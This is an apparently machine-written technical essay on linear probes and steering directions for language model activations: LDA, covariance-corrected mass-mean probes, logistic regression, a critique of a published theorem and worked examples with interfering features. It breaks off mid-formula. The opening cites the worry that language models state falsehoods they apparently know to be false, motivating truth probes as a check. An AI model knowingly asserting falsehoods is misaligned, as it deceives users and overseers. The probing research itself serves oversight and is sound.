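# Linear discriminant and mass-mean probes: what the shared-covariance Gaussian assumption gives and where it fails

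## Background: activations, linear probes and the Gaussian picture of two classes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the internal state of a neural network. In a language model, the concept might be whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive. While the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one list and compares it with a threshold. Interest in probes comes partly from a worry, described in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), that language models sometimes produce falsehoods they apparently "know" to be false, so inspecting the output alone may not be enough.

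Researchers usually find a probe's weights by optimisation, adjusting them until the probe predicts the labels well. For some probes, a formula gives the weights directly from two averages and a matrix of variances and covariances. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method from the 1930s, works this way, and the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe is the same method under a newer name. The formula is optimal if the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud and the two clouds have the same shape. Real activations may not meet these conditions, and researchers also use probe directions to change what the model outputs, which is a different task from predicting labels.

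### From a sentence to a point

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from them and adds it back in. The residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), is the sum of a token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation vector, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

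A vector with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The individual axes of this space are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. This is a good reason to look for a concept along a direction, which may combine all the axes, rather than in a single entry.

Finding a direction for truth requires labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark wrote datasets of simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They ran the statements through models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and kept one activation per statement, taken at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. By that position the model has processed the whole statement, so the activation can carry information about all of it. Each statement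 becomes a labelled point, and the dataset becomes two clouds of points, one for true statements and one for false statements.

Marks and Tegmark tried to make truth the main difference between the clouds. In their false statements about cities, countries appear with the same frequencies as in the true ones, so that sentences ending in "China" are not disproportionately true. Otherwise a probe might detect the country's name instead of truth. The true and false statements in these simple datasets separate visibly in plots along the two axes of greatest variation.

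### The shape of a cloud

Two dimensions are enough to illustrate every term that follows, so this section uses an imaginary model whose activations have only two entries, x₁ (horizontal) and x₂ (vertical), rather than thousands. The numbers come from an example that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used to explain classifiers of brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

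The mean of a class is the average of its points, which is the centre of the cloud. Let the true statements have mean (1.5, 0) and the false ones (−1.5, 0), so that the two clouds are side by side, centred at the same height.

The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. In the example, both classes have a variance of 1.02 in x₁, a variance of 0.15 in x₂ and a covariance of −0.30. Each cloud is therefore a flat ellipse that slopes down to the right, so a true statement further right than the average true statement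 will probably also be a little lower.

These figures describe the within-class covariance Σ, which is computed from each point's deviation from its own class mean and pooled over the two classes. The total covariance uses deviations from the overall mean instead, so it also includes the gap between the classes. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the total variance of x₁ is 3.27 instead of 1.02, while the other entries stay the same because the class means differ only in x₁. Both matrices are called "the covariance of the activations", so it is worth checking which one an author means.

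A multivariate Gaussian extends the bell curve to several dimensions. In two dimensions, its density looks like a smooth hill with its summit at the mean μ and elliptical contour lines. The mean and the covariance matrix Σ determine it completely, since the density at a point x is proportional to exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. Under the shared-covariance assumption, also called homoscedasticity, the two classes have different means but contour lines of the same size, shape and tilt.

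Whitening is a change of coordinates that makes such hills round. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the within-class covariance, gives each class a variance of 1 in every direction and removes the correlations. In the example, this squeezes each ellipse slightly along its long axis and stretches it about fourfold along its short one. A single transformation turns both ellipses into circles because the classes share a covariance. If one ellipse sloped upwards and the other downwards, no single linear transformation could turn both into circles of variance 1.

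### Three directions for a probe

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold. Its score for an activation x is wᵀx, the sum of x's entries, each multiplied by its weight. In the picture, this amounts to projecting every point onto a line along w, so the two clouds become two groups of points on that line. The threshold is a cut between the groups. In the plane, the cut is a straight line perpendicular to w, and in higher dimensions it is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

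The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well the heaps separate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, and multiplying w by a positive number leaves it unchanged. In the example, the two clouds coincide when projected onto the vertical axis, so the AUROC is 0.5. They overlap only a little when projected onto the horizontal axis, and the AUROC is about 0.98.

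The most obvious choice for w is the difference of means, Δμ, also called the plain mass-mean direction. This is the vector from the average false activation to the average true one. Here it is (3, 0), which points to the right. Δμ does not depend on how the points spread around their means.

The corrected direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse within-class covariance. LDA and the corrected, or "whitened", mass-mean probe both use this direction. In the example it is proportional to (1, 2), so x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁, even though x₂ is on average the same for true and false statements. Haufe and colleagues chose their numbers to produce this counterintuitive result. Because the ellipses slope downward, a point with a high x₁ for its class tends to have a low x₂, and adding 2x₂ to the score cancels much of the deviation. The average scores of the two classes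 remain 3 apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1.01 to 0.65, and the AUROC rises above 0.999. Scoring with the corrected direction is equivalent to whitening the activations and then projecting them onto the line that joins the two new means.

Logistic regression finds its weights without modelling how the activations are distributed. It converts the score into a probability, σ(wᵀx + b), where b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means, Δμ, depends only on the class means, whereas logistic regression uses all the training activations and may separate the classes better when the means are a poor guide. Logistic regression and LDA agree on the direction for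 Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, but otherwise their directions can differ.

### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A probe uses w only to compute a number from the activation, which doesn't affect the model's output. Steering instead adds the direction to the activation while the model is running, replacing h with h + a·w, where a sets the strength. All later layers then work from the altered activation, so the output may change. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains its vector from just two prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the activations of one from those of the other. When many labelled examples are available, a common choice is the difference of means, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes.

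The direction that best detects a concept need not be the best one to push along, as the two-dimensional example shows. If we push the average false statement, at (−1.5, 0), along the corrected direction until its score equals that of the average true statement, it ends up at (−0.9, 1.2). It has barely moved towards the true cloud, and it sits about three standard deviations above the usual height of either class. Pushing it by the full difference of means instead lands exactly on the average true activation.

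Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from data, while a pattern records how the signal shows up in the data. A good filter often gives weight to something unrelated to the signal in order to subtract it. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size even though only the first contains the brain signal. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of the signal might therefore operate in the wrong place. In the example with two clouds, the corrected direction is the filter and the difference of means is the pattern.

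In activations, other features of the text play the role of the heartbeat. If such a feature's direction is not at right angles to the concept's direction, the feature adds variation to the score that is unrelated to the concept. The corrected direction reduces this interference, but it may still be a poor direction for steering the model.

The geometry of the clouds describes where activations lie, but the effect of a push depends on what the later layers compute from the new position, so none of this proves that the difference of means steers well. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a successful probe establishes a correlation between the activations and a property, but leaves open whether the model uses that property in its predictions. The causal relevance of a direction is how far moving activations along it changes the output in the way the concept predicts,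 and this has to be measured by intervening. A stronger push also tends to disturb everything else the model does, so a fair comparison between directions has to account for this disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compare directions at strengths that alter the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

### A short history

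The corrected direction goes back to Fisher (1936), who used iris measurements in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* to find the weighted sum that maximizes the difference between species relative to the variation within a species. That criterion does not itself require Gaussian classes. In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938), Fisher wrote that such a function discriminates between the chosen classes better than any other linear function. Belinkov traces the probing of language representations to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and likened them to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing the model. The term "mass mean" comes from *Inference-Time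 Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), whose "mass mean shift" steers a model by moving the outputs of selected attention heads, which are components within a layer, along the vector from the false mean to the truthful mean. Marks and Tegmark then used the same vector as a probe, added the covariance correction for data resembling the training set, and observed that the corrected version coincides with Fisher's method. In the best-known experiments showing that mass-mean directions change a model's answers, they used the difference of means without the correction.

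## From equal covariances to a linear rule, and the link to logistic regression

The corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ follows from a short calculation. Suppose the activations of true statements follow a Gaussian with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of false statements a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The log-likelihood ratio at an activation x is the logarithm of the ratio of the true-statement density to the false-statement density at x. If there are equal numbers of true and false statements, it is positive where true statements are more common. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score computed from x detects more true statements at any given false-alarm rate.

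### Where the quadratic terms go

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared distance (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), minus half the logarithm of the determinant of Σ, which measures the volume of the cloud. Subtracting one class from the other gives

log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = −½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½ log(det Σ₁ / det Σ₀).

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the powers of x turns this into

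−½ xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)ᵀx + a constant.

The first term is quadratic in x, so the boundary between the classes is in general a curved surface. Under the shared-covariance assumption, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the same matrix Σ. The quadratic term vanishes, the determinants cancel, and what remains is

log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)ᵀ(x − m), where m = ½(μ₁ + μ₀) is the midpoint between the means.

This is a linear probe with weights Σ⁻¹Δμ and a cut through the midpoint. If a share π of the statements is true, Bayes' rule adds log(π/(1 − π)) to the ratio, which moves the cut towards the rarer class and leaves the weights alone. The result is the log-odds that x is true, and converting log-odds to a probability takes the S-shaped function σ:

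P(true | x) = σ(wᵀx + b), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ and b = −wᵀm + log(π/(1 − π)).

In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang start from the same weights and intercept. The resulting formula for the probability is exactly the one that logistic regression assumes.

In the two-dimensional example from the background section, w is (7.1, 14.3) and b is zero. A statement at (0, 0.1) lies horizontally halfway between the clouds and slightly above their common height. The difference of means gives it a score of zero, which favors neither true nor false. The covariance-corrected log-odds are 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% probability that the statement is true.

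### How well the best score can do

A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so the accuracy of any linear probe on such data has a simple formula. Draw one true and one false statement at random and subtract their scores. The difference has mean wᵀΔμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

AUROC = Φ(wᵀΔμ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the corrected direction, wᵀΔμ and wᵀΣw both equal ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. Statisticians write this quantity as D² and call D the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the two means after whitening. The AUROC is then Φ(D/√2). With balanced classes, a probe that cuts at the midpoint mislabels a share Φ(−D/2) of the statements, and no classifier of any kind does better.

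| D | AUROC | Error rate, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2% |

In the example, D is 4.6, which gives an error rate of 1%. The plain difference of means has an error rate of 7% on the same data. The two AUROCs, 0.9995 and 0.98, look much closer together than the error rates because AUROC is compressed near its maximum of 1. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker invert the formula to estimate D as √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which they report alongside the AUROC. When they carried probes from one language model to another through a linear map, the probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance, but only 65–79% of its estimated D.

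### What needs no Gaussian

The optimality claims above rest on the Gaussian assumption, but the direction itself does not. Written as a formula, Fisher's criterion is to maximise

J(w) = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes the same ratio with matrices of between-class and within-class scatter. Substituting v = Σ^(1/2)w turns the denominator into the squared length of v and the numerator into the squared inner product of v with Σ^(−1/2)Δμ, the whitened difference of means. For a v of fixed length, this is largest when v is parallel to the whitened difference. Converting back gives w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, and the maximum of J is D². The argument uses only the means and the pooled covariance, so it holds for classes of any shape. If the classes are not Gaussian, however, the direction with the largest J is not guaranteed to give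 the highest AUROC or the fewest errors.

Ordinary least squares leads to the same place. Code the labels as 1 and 0 and fit the linear function of x that minimises the squared error. The weights are the inverse of the total covariance multiplied by the covariance between x and the label, and the latter is π(1 − π)Δμ. LDA uses the within-class covariance instead, but the two matrices differ by a single term:

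Σ_total = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying Σ_total by the corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ gives (1 + π(1 − π)D²)Δμ. So Σ_total⁻¹Δμ is Σ⁻¹Δμ divided by 1 + π(1 − π)D², which has the same direction. Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove the corresponding result for finite samples, with or without a ridge penalty. Least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights therefore gives the ridge direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, up to length.

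Whitening with the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance therefore does not change AUROC. It does change the length of the weight vector, which matters to anyone who reads the scores as log-odds. In the example, the total covariance shrinks the weights by a factor of 6.4, so the statement at (0, 0.1) gets a probability of 56% instead of 81%.

The equivalence with least squares also removes a common worry about LDA. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it may seem hopeless to estimate them all for the sake of one direction. The probe needs only the product Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is the solution of a regression with 4,097 coefficients, no more than logistic regression fits. (The number of examples still has to be large enough for Σ to have an inverse.)

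The angle between the corrected direction and the difference of means depends on Σ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that the two directions coincide when the shared covariance is spherical, with the same variance in every direction. More generally, they coincide exactly when Δμ lies along one of the axes of the ellipsoid. Otherwise they differ, but always by less than 90 degrees. If r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance, the cosine of the angle between them is at least 2√r/(1 + r). This bound is 0.8 for r = 4 but only 0.2 for r = 100, so the directions can be nearly perpendicular when the clouds are strongly elongated. In the example, r is about 20 and the cosine is 0.45, which gives an angle of 63 degrees.

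### Logistic regression and Theorem F.1

Logistic regression fits w and b by minimising the average of −log P(correct label). With unlimited data, this average is the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty in the labels given x, which doesn't depend on the probe. The second is the discrepancy between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, which is zero only when they agree. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the true probability is σ(wᵀx + b) with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Logistic regression fits probabilities of this form, so it recovers these weights exactly, in length as well as direction.

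Marks and Tegmark state this equivalence as Theorem F.1, for classes with means θ and −θ. Their proof whitens the data, which turns the classes into spherical Gaussians centred at Σ^(−1/2)θ and −Σ^(−1/2)θ. By symmetry, the best weights then lie along the line between the centres. Undoing the whitening gives Σ⁻¹θ, which is parallel to the corrected direction because Δμ = 2θ.

The argument is sound for weights of any length, but the printed theorem restricts the search to weight vectors φ of length 1. A weight vector φ on the original data corresponds to Σ^(1/2)φ on the whitened data, so whitening turns the sphere of unit vectors into an ellipsoid. The proof keeps the condition ‖φ‖ = 1 after whitening, and so wrongly treats the constraint as still spherically symmetric. The theorem also has "arg min" in front of a log-likelihood where the argument needs a maximum, but this is only a sign error.

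The printed statement is badly proved, and the example shows that it is also false. The unconstrained weights (7.1, 14.3) have length 16. Among weight vectors of length 1, the one with the lowest logistic loss points along roughly (1, 0.2), much closer to the difference of means (1, 0) than to the corrected direction (1, 2). Its average loss is 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the unit vector along the corrected direction. This happens because short weights keep every score close to zero, where the loss falls almost in proportion to the score, so widening the gap between the means matters more than reducing the spread.

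Deleting the constraint on length corrects the theorem. Footnote 6 of the paper summarises this version in words, mentioning infinite data and equal covariances but no such constraint.

### What a penalty on the weights does

The constraint is relevant in practice because most practitioners fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which also favours short weights. For Gaussian classes, the penalty's effect on the direction of w has a closed form.

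Write p for the predicted probability σ(wᵀx + b) and y for the label, 1 or 0. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the derivatives with respect to b and w are zero:

E[p − y] = 0 and E[(p − y)x] + λw = 0.

The first equation makes the total error on true statements, π times the average of 1 − p, equal to the total error on false ones, 1 − π times the average of p. Call this common value A. The second equation needs Stein's lemma, an identity for a Gaussian x with mean μ and covariance Σ: for any smooth function g, E[g(x)x] = E[g(x)]μ + Σ·E[∇g(x)], where ∇g is the gradient. Here the gradient of p is p(1 − p)w. Applying the lemma to each class and adding the results gives

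cΣw + λw = AΔμ, where c is the average of p(1 − p) over all statements.

Solving for w yields

w ∝ (Σ + κI)⁻¹Δμ, with κ = λ/c.

This belongs to the ridge family. Setting λ to zero recovers the corrected direction and gives a second proof of the repaired theorem. As λ grows, κ grows too, and the direction approaches the plain difference of means. The classes need not be balanced, as long as b is free and unpenalized.

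Constraining the length of the weights works the same way, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of λ. In the example, unit length corresponds to κ ≈ 1.3, larger than the variance of the clouds in any direction. If the required length is greater than the length of the unconstrained weights, the multiplier is negative and the solution lies beyond the corrected end of the ridge family.

Since p(1 − p) never exceeds ¼, κ is at least 4λ and can be much larger. When a probe separates the classes well, nearly all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the factor c is tiny and even a seemingly negligible penalty can noticeably change the probe's direction. Two papers that both report "logistic regression" may therefore have tested quite different directions.

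Scaling the inputs also changes the direction a penalised probe finds. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a penalised logistic probe, a common precaution. In the original coordinates, the penalty then adds a multiple of the diagonal matrix of variances to Σ, instead of a multiple of the identity. With a strong penalty, the direction approaches the difference of means with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance. Rescaling doesn't change the scores from unpenalised logistic regression or LDA, because their weights adjust to compensate for a linear change of coordinates.

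### When data are limited

With unlimited Gaussian data, the choice of loss function hardly affects the direction. Mai and Liao show this for a wide class of smooth convex losses, and Lee and Wang show that the direction found by the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin, also tends to a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δμ. The methods differ in how quickly they converge as the amount of data grows.

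Efron (1975) measured this for LDA and logistic regression. Every classifier trained on a finite sample makes somewhat more errors than the best possible one, and for both methods this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The asymptotic relative efficiency is the excess of LDA divided by that of logistic regression, in the limit of large n. Efron found that it was typically between one half and two thirds for class separations of practical interest. At one half, logistic regression needs about twice as many examples as LDA to reach the same error rate.

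The gap exists because LDA uses information that logistic regression does not. Under the Gaussian model, every activation helps estimate the class means and the covariance, even if it is far from the boundary. In logistic regression, a point that the probe already classifies with confidence has almost no influence on the weights. For classes with a minimum error rate of 4–10%, Lee and Wang found that the support vector machine was two fifths to two thirds as efficient as LDA, and that boosting, which builds a classifier in stages by reweighting the data, was one fifth to one half as efficient. Their efficiency relative to LDA fell quickly as the classes moved apart.

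By the formulas above, an error rate of 4–10% corresponds to a D between 2.6 and 3.5 and an AUROC between about 0.965 and 0.993. Good truth and sentiment probes score in or near this range, so the comparison covers a degree of class separation relevant to activations. But Efron's analysis and Lee and Wang's both hold the dimension fixed while n goes to infinity, which doesn't match probing datasets, since these often have fewer examples than an activation has entries.

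Mai and Liao study the harder case in which the dimension d and the number of examples n are both large and comparable in size. They prove that the fitted weights are close to

(λI + θC)⁻¹(ημ + noise),

where C is the shared covariance, the class means are μ and −μ, and θ and η are positive numbers that depend on the loss and the data. This is the ridge form again, with an added random term. The size of the noise relative to η is at least √(d/n), whatever the loss, so ten examples per dimension still leave a factor of 0.3. Among all the losses they consider, the square loss gives the lowest error. Since least squares and LDA share a direction, this is a victory for LDA over logistic regression, and it holds without a penalty as well as with the best penalty for each method. In simulations with 300 dimensions, the predicted error rates matched the observed ones almost exactly. The result extends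 to some non-Gaussian mixtures, under an additional condition on the data.

All this supports the closed-form probe if its model is right. Shen and Dong (2025) explain in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* that LDA forces the weights of every class to share one inverse covariance, which helps when the classes do share it, whereas logistic regression is more flexible when they do not.

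Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared a generative classifier, which models how the inputs of each class arise, with logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, which models only the label given the input. With enough data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as the generative classifier. But the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the dimension, while under suitable conditions the number the generative classifier needs grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. In experiments on 15 standard datasets, the generative classifier often did better with little data, and logistic regression tended to catch up as the data grew.

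The generative classifier in that comparison is naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class. Ng and Jordan note that, for continuous inputs, it is equivalent to discriminant analysis with a diagonal covariance matrix. The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, and a modest sample is enough to get all of them roughly right at once. This argument does not apply to the full matrix Σ⁻¹, which mixes the coordinates.

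The diagonal assumption is also a poor one for activations, because it depends on the choice of axes and the axes of the residual stream are not special. In the two-dimensional example, the class means have the same x₂ value, so naive Bayes gives x₂ a weight of zero and returns the plain difference of means. The correction helped there only because it used the covariance that naive Bayes ignores. The logarithmic rate therefore doesn't support using the corrected mass-mean probe.

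### When a hyperplane separates the training data

The comparisons so far assume that unpenalised logistic regression has a solution. It has none if a hyperplane separates all the true training statements from all the false ones. Doubling the weights of a probe that separates them moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label, which lowers the loss. Repeated doubling drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without bound.

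Linearly separable data are normal for probes. If n points are in general position in a space of at least n − 1 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate them under any labelling, even a random one. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets contains 354 statements, while their models' activations have thousands of dimensions. Gao and colleagues also observed that labelled activations are often nearly separable.

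The length of the weight vector diverges, but its direction can still converge. Marks and Tegmark rely on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues (2018), which shows that gradient descent on the logistic loss, applied to separable data, converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator. This is the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points of both classes. Sadeghi and Becker note that penalised logistic regression also converges to this direction as the penalty goes to zero.

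The maximum-margin direction depends only on the few points nearest the boundary, whereas Δμ and Σ are averages over all the points. A handful of unusual or mislabelled statements can therefore rotate this direction. It also depends on how the coordinates are scaled, because the margin is a Euclidean distance. This is consistent with the repaired form of Theorem F.1, which applies in the limit of large samples, where the classes are never separable because Gaussian clouds overlap. A probing study with a few hundred statements is far from that limit.

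A penalty restores a finite solution, and its strength affects both the probe's accuracy and the stability of its direction. Gao and colleagues compared probes on six language models and six datasets, choosing the best layer for each on validation data. A logistic probe with a tuned penalty averaged 86.6% accuracy, about 3 percentage points more than one with the fixed penalty λ = 1/n and 4 points more than the difference of means. They also refitted the probes many times, each time dropping a random fifth of the data, and measured the cosine between the resulting directions. The median cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. The difference of means was even more stable on average, as expected, because it requires no matrix inverse and gives no extra weight to points near the boundary.

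The covariance-corrected probe and logistic regression can resemble each other on real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank competing instructions, applied the difference of means, the corrected direction and logistic regression to Llama-3.1-8B. Its plots show each probe's score against the main axis of the remaining variation. The clouds of points are tilted for the difference of means, so its score also varies with something other than the label, but they are not tilted for the other two probes. This resemblance is what the theory predicts, although the comparison is loose because the plots use a different layer for each method.

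### The same direction has the same effect

If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and data are ample, the covariance-corrected direction and the unpenalised logistic direction are the same. Steering with either at the same strength therefore has the same effect on the output, and no experiment is needed to compare them. The corrected direction cannot be more causally relevant than the logistic one, however well or badly they steer.

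If the corrected direction steers better than a logistic probe, the experiment must violate at least one of these conditions, because it has too few examples, a regularization penalty, or classes that do not fit the model. If the plain difference of means steers better, that favours leaving the correction out.

Marks and Tegmark make a more modest claim in the same footnote, and it still holds. Mass-mean probing gives two vectors, Σ⁻¹Δμ to set the decision boundary and Δμ as a candidate for the concept's direction, while logistic regression gives only the first. Under the shared-covariance model, though, multiplying the logistic weights by the within-class covariance Σ recovers Δμ. In the example, Σ turns (7.1, 14.3) into (3, 0).

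## How mass-mean probes handle an interfering feature

Marks and Tegmark suspect that interference between features is typical of deep networks. They cite the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Mass-mean probing therefore has two formulas, one that ignores the interference and one that compensates for it.

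### One formula for new datasets, one for familiar data

Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall mean from the activations. For a dataset that differs from the training set, their probe is

p(x) = σ(Δμᵀx),

and for data drawn from the same distribution as the training set it is

p(x) = σ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹x).

They trained each probe on 80% of a dataset. They used the corrected formula only on the remaining 20% and the plain formula on all other datasets, because Σ describes how features vary in the training data, and those features may vary differently in other datasets.

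Only the corrected score can be read as log-odds, and it does not depend on the units of the activations. The plain score grows with the square of the units, so multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies Δμᵀx by 100, although the predicted labels and the AUROC stay the same. Activation scale varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model, so the scores of two equally accurate plain probes could differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

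### Whitening the activations and the difference of means

The corrected score can be rewritten as

ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹x = (Σ^(−1/2)Δμ)ᵀ(Σ^(−1/2)x).

The corrected probe is therefore the plain mass-mean probe in whitened coordinates, as Marks and Tegmark note.

Both x and Δμ need the transformation because Δμ is a difference between two activations, so it also changes with the coordinates. Whitening x alone gives the weights Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. This divides Δμ by the standard deviation along each axis of the ellipsoid, whereas the full correction divides it by the variance.

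*Covariance-Aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar transformation on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with one vector per class. Transforming both the image vectors and the class vectors raised average accuracy over ten datasets by 2.1 percentage points with one image encoder and 1.9 with another. Transforming only the image vectors raised it by 0.6 and 0.8 points, and transforming only the class vectors gained almost nothing or slightly lowered it. Transforming one set of vectors therefore gave less than half the gain of transforming both, although the matrix used was computed from unlabelled images and so mixes the spread within classes with the differences between them.

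### A feature that is independent of the label

Marks and Tegmark illustrate interference with a sketch of hypothetical data. Truth has a direction θt, and another feature f, which varies independently of truth, has a direction θf that is not perpendicular to θt. In statements about cities, f might be how well known the city is.

To put numbers on this, let

x = yθt + fθf + noise,

where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Both directions have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5, so they are 60° apart. The feature f has mean 0 and variance 9, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. All the random quantities are Gaussian.

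The difference of means is 2θt because f averages to zero in both classes, so the plain mass-mean direction is exactly the truth direction. However, it is a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of 0.78. Projecting x onto θt gives y + 0.5f + noise, and f contributes 2.25 of the within-class variance of 3.25.

The within-class covariance is Σ = I + 9θfθfᵀ. Its inverse divides the component of a vector along θf by 10 and leaves the rest alone, which can be written as Σ⁻¹ = I − 0.9θfθfᵀ. Since θt has a component of 0.5 along θf, the corrected direction is

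Σ⁻¹θt = θt − 0.45θf.

The covariance-corrected direction lies 27° from θt and 87° from θf. Its score is 0.775y + 0.05f + noise, so f has little effect on it. The gap between the class averages shrinks from 2 to 1.55, but the within-class standard deviation shrinks more, from 1.80 to 0.88, and the AUROC rises to 0.89. Whitening compresses the data along θf by a factor of about 3.2, which widens the angle between θt and θf from 60° to 80°. Projecting onto the whitened θt therefore picks up much less of f.

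Without f, the AUROC would be 0.92. The correction can't recover all of the loss, because a direction that avoids θf also loses the part of θt that lies along θf. But the remaining loss is bounded. As the variance of f grows, the corrected direction approaches θt − 0.5θf, which is perpendicular to θf, and its AUROC settles at just under 0.89, while the AUROC of the plain direction falls towards 0.5.

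Suppose we steer by adding a vector just long enough to bring the average false activation to the average true score. Along the difference of means, that vector is 2θt, which changes truth and leaves f unchanged. Along the corrected direction, it is 2.06θt − 0.93θf, which also lowers f by about a third of its standard deviation.

This suggests using the corrected direction for detection and the difference of means for steering, and not expecting the weights of a good logistic probe to be the model's own truth direction. The advice about detection follows from the mathematics. The advice about steering needs an extra assumption, because which push has fewer side effects depends on how later layers compute f. If they separate f cleanly from truth, only the corrected push disturbs it. If they instead compute f as the projection θfᵀx, the corrected push changes it by only 0.1, because that push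 is nearly perpendicular to θf, whereas the plain push changes it by 1.

The advice also depends on f being independent of the label.

### A feature that follows the label

Now let f = y + variation, with the same within-class variance of 9. True statements have a higher f on average, so f is a confound. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as such a feature. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and a true statement about a city's country usually contains a closely associated pair like this.

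The difference of means becomes 2(θt + θf). It now lies 30° from the truth direction, halfway towards the confound, and more data would not move it. The covariance matrix is the same as before, because it measures only variation within classes. Multiplying by its inverse gives

Σ⁻¹(θt + θf) = θt + θf − 0.9 × 1.5θf = θt − 0.35θf,

which is about 20° from θt, on the side away from θf. The correction has moved the direction closer to the concept this time, and it raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.92.

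One formula covers both examples. Write ρ for the inner product of θt and θf, v for the within-class variance of f, and s for the strength of the confound, so that f = sy + variation. The difference of means is then proportional to θt + sθf, and the corrected direction is proportional to

θt + βθf, with β = (s − ρv)/(1 + v).

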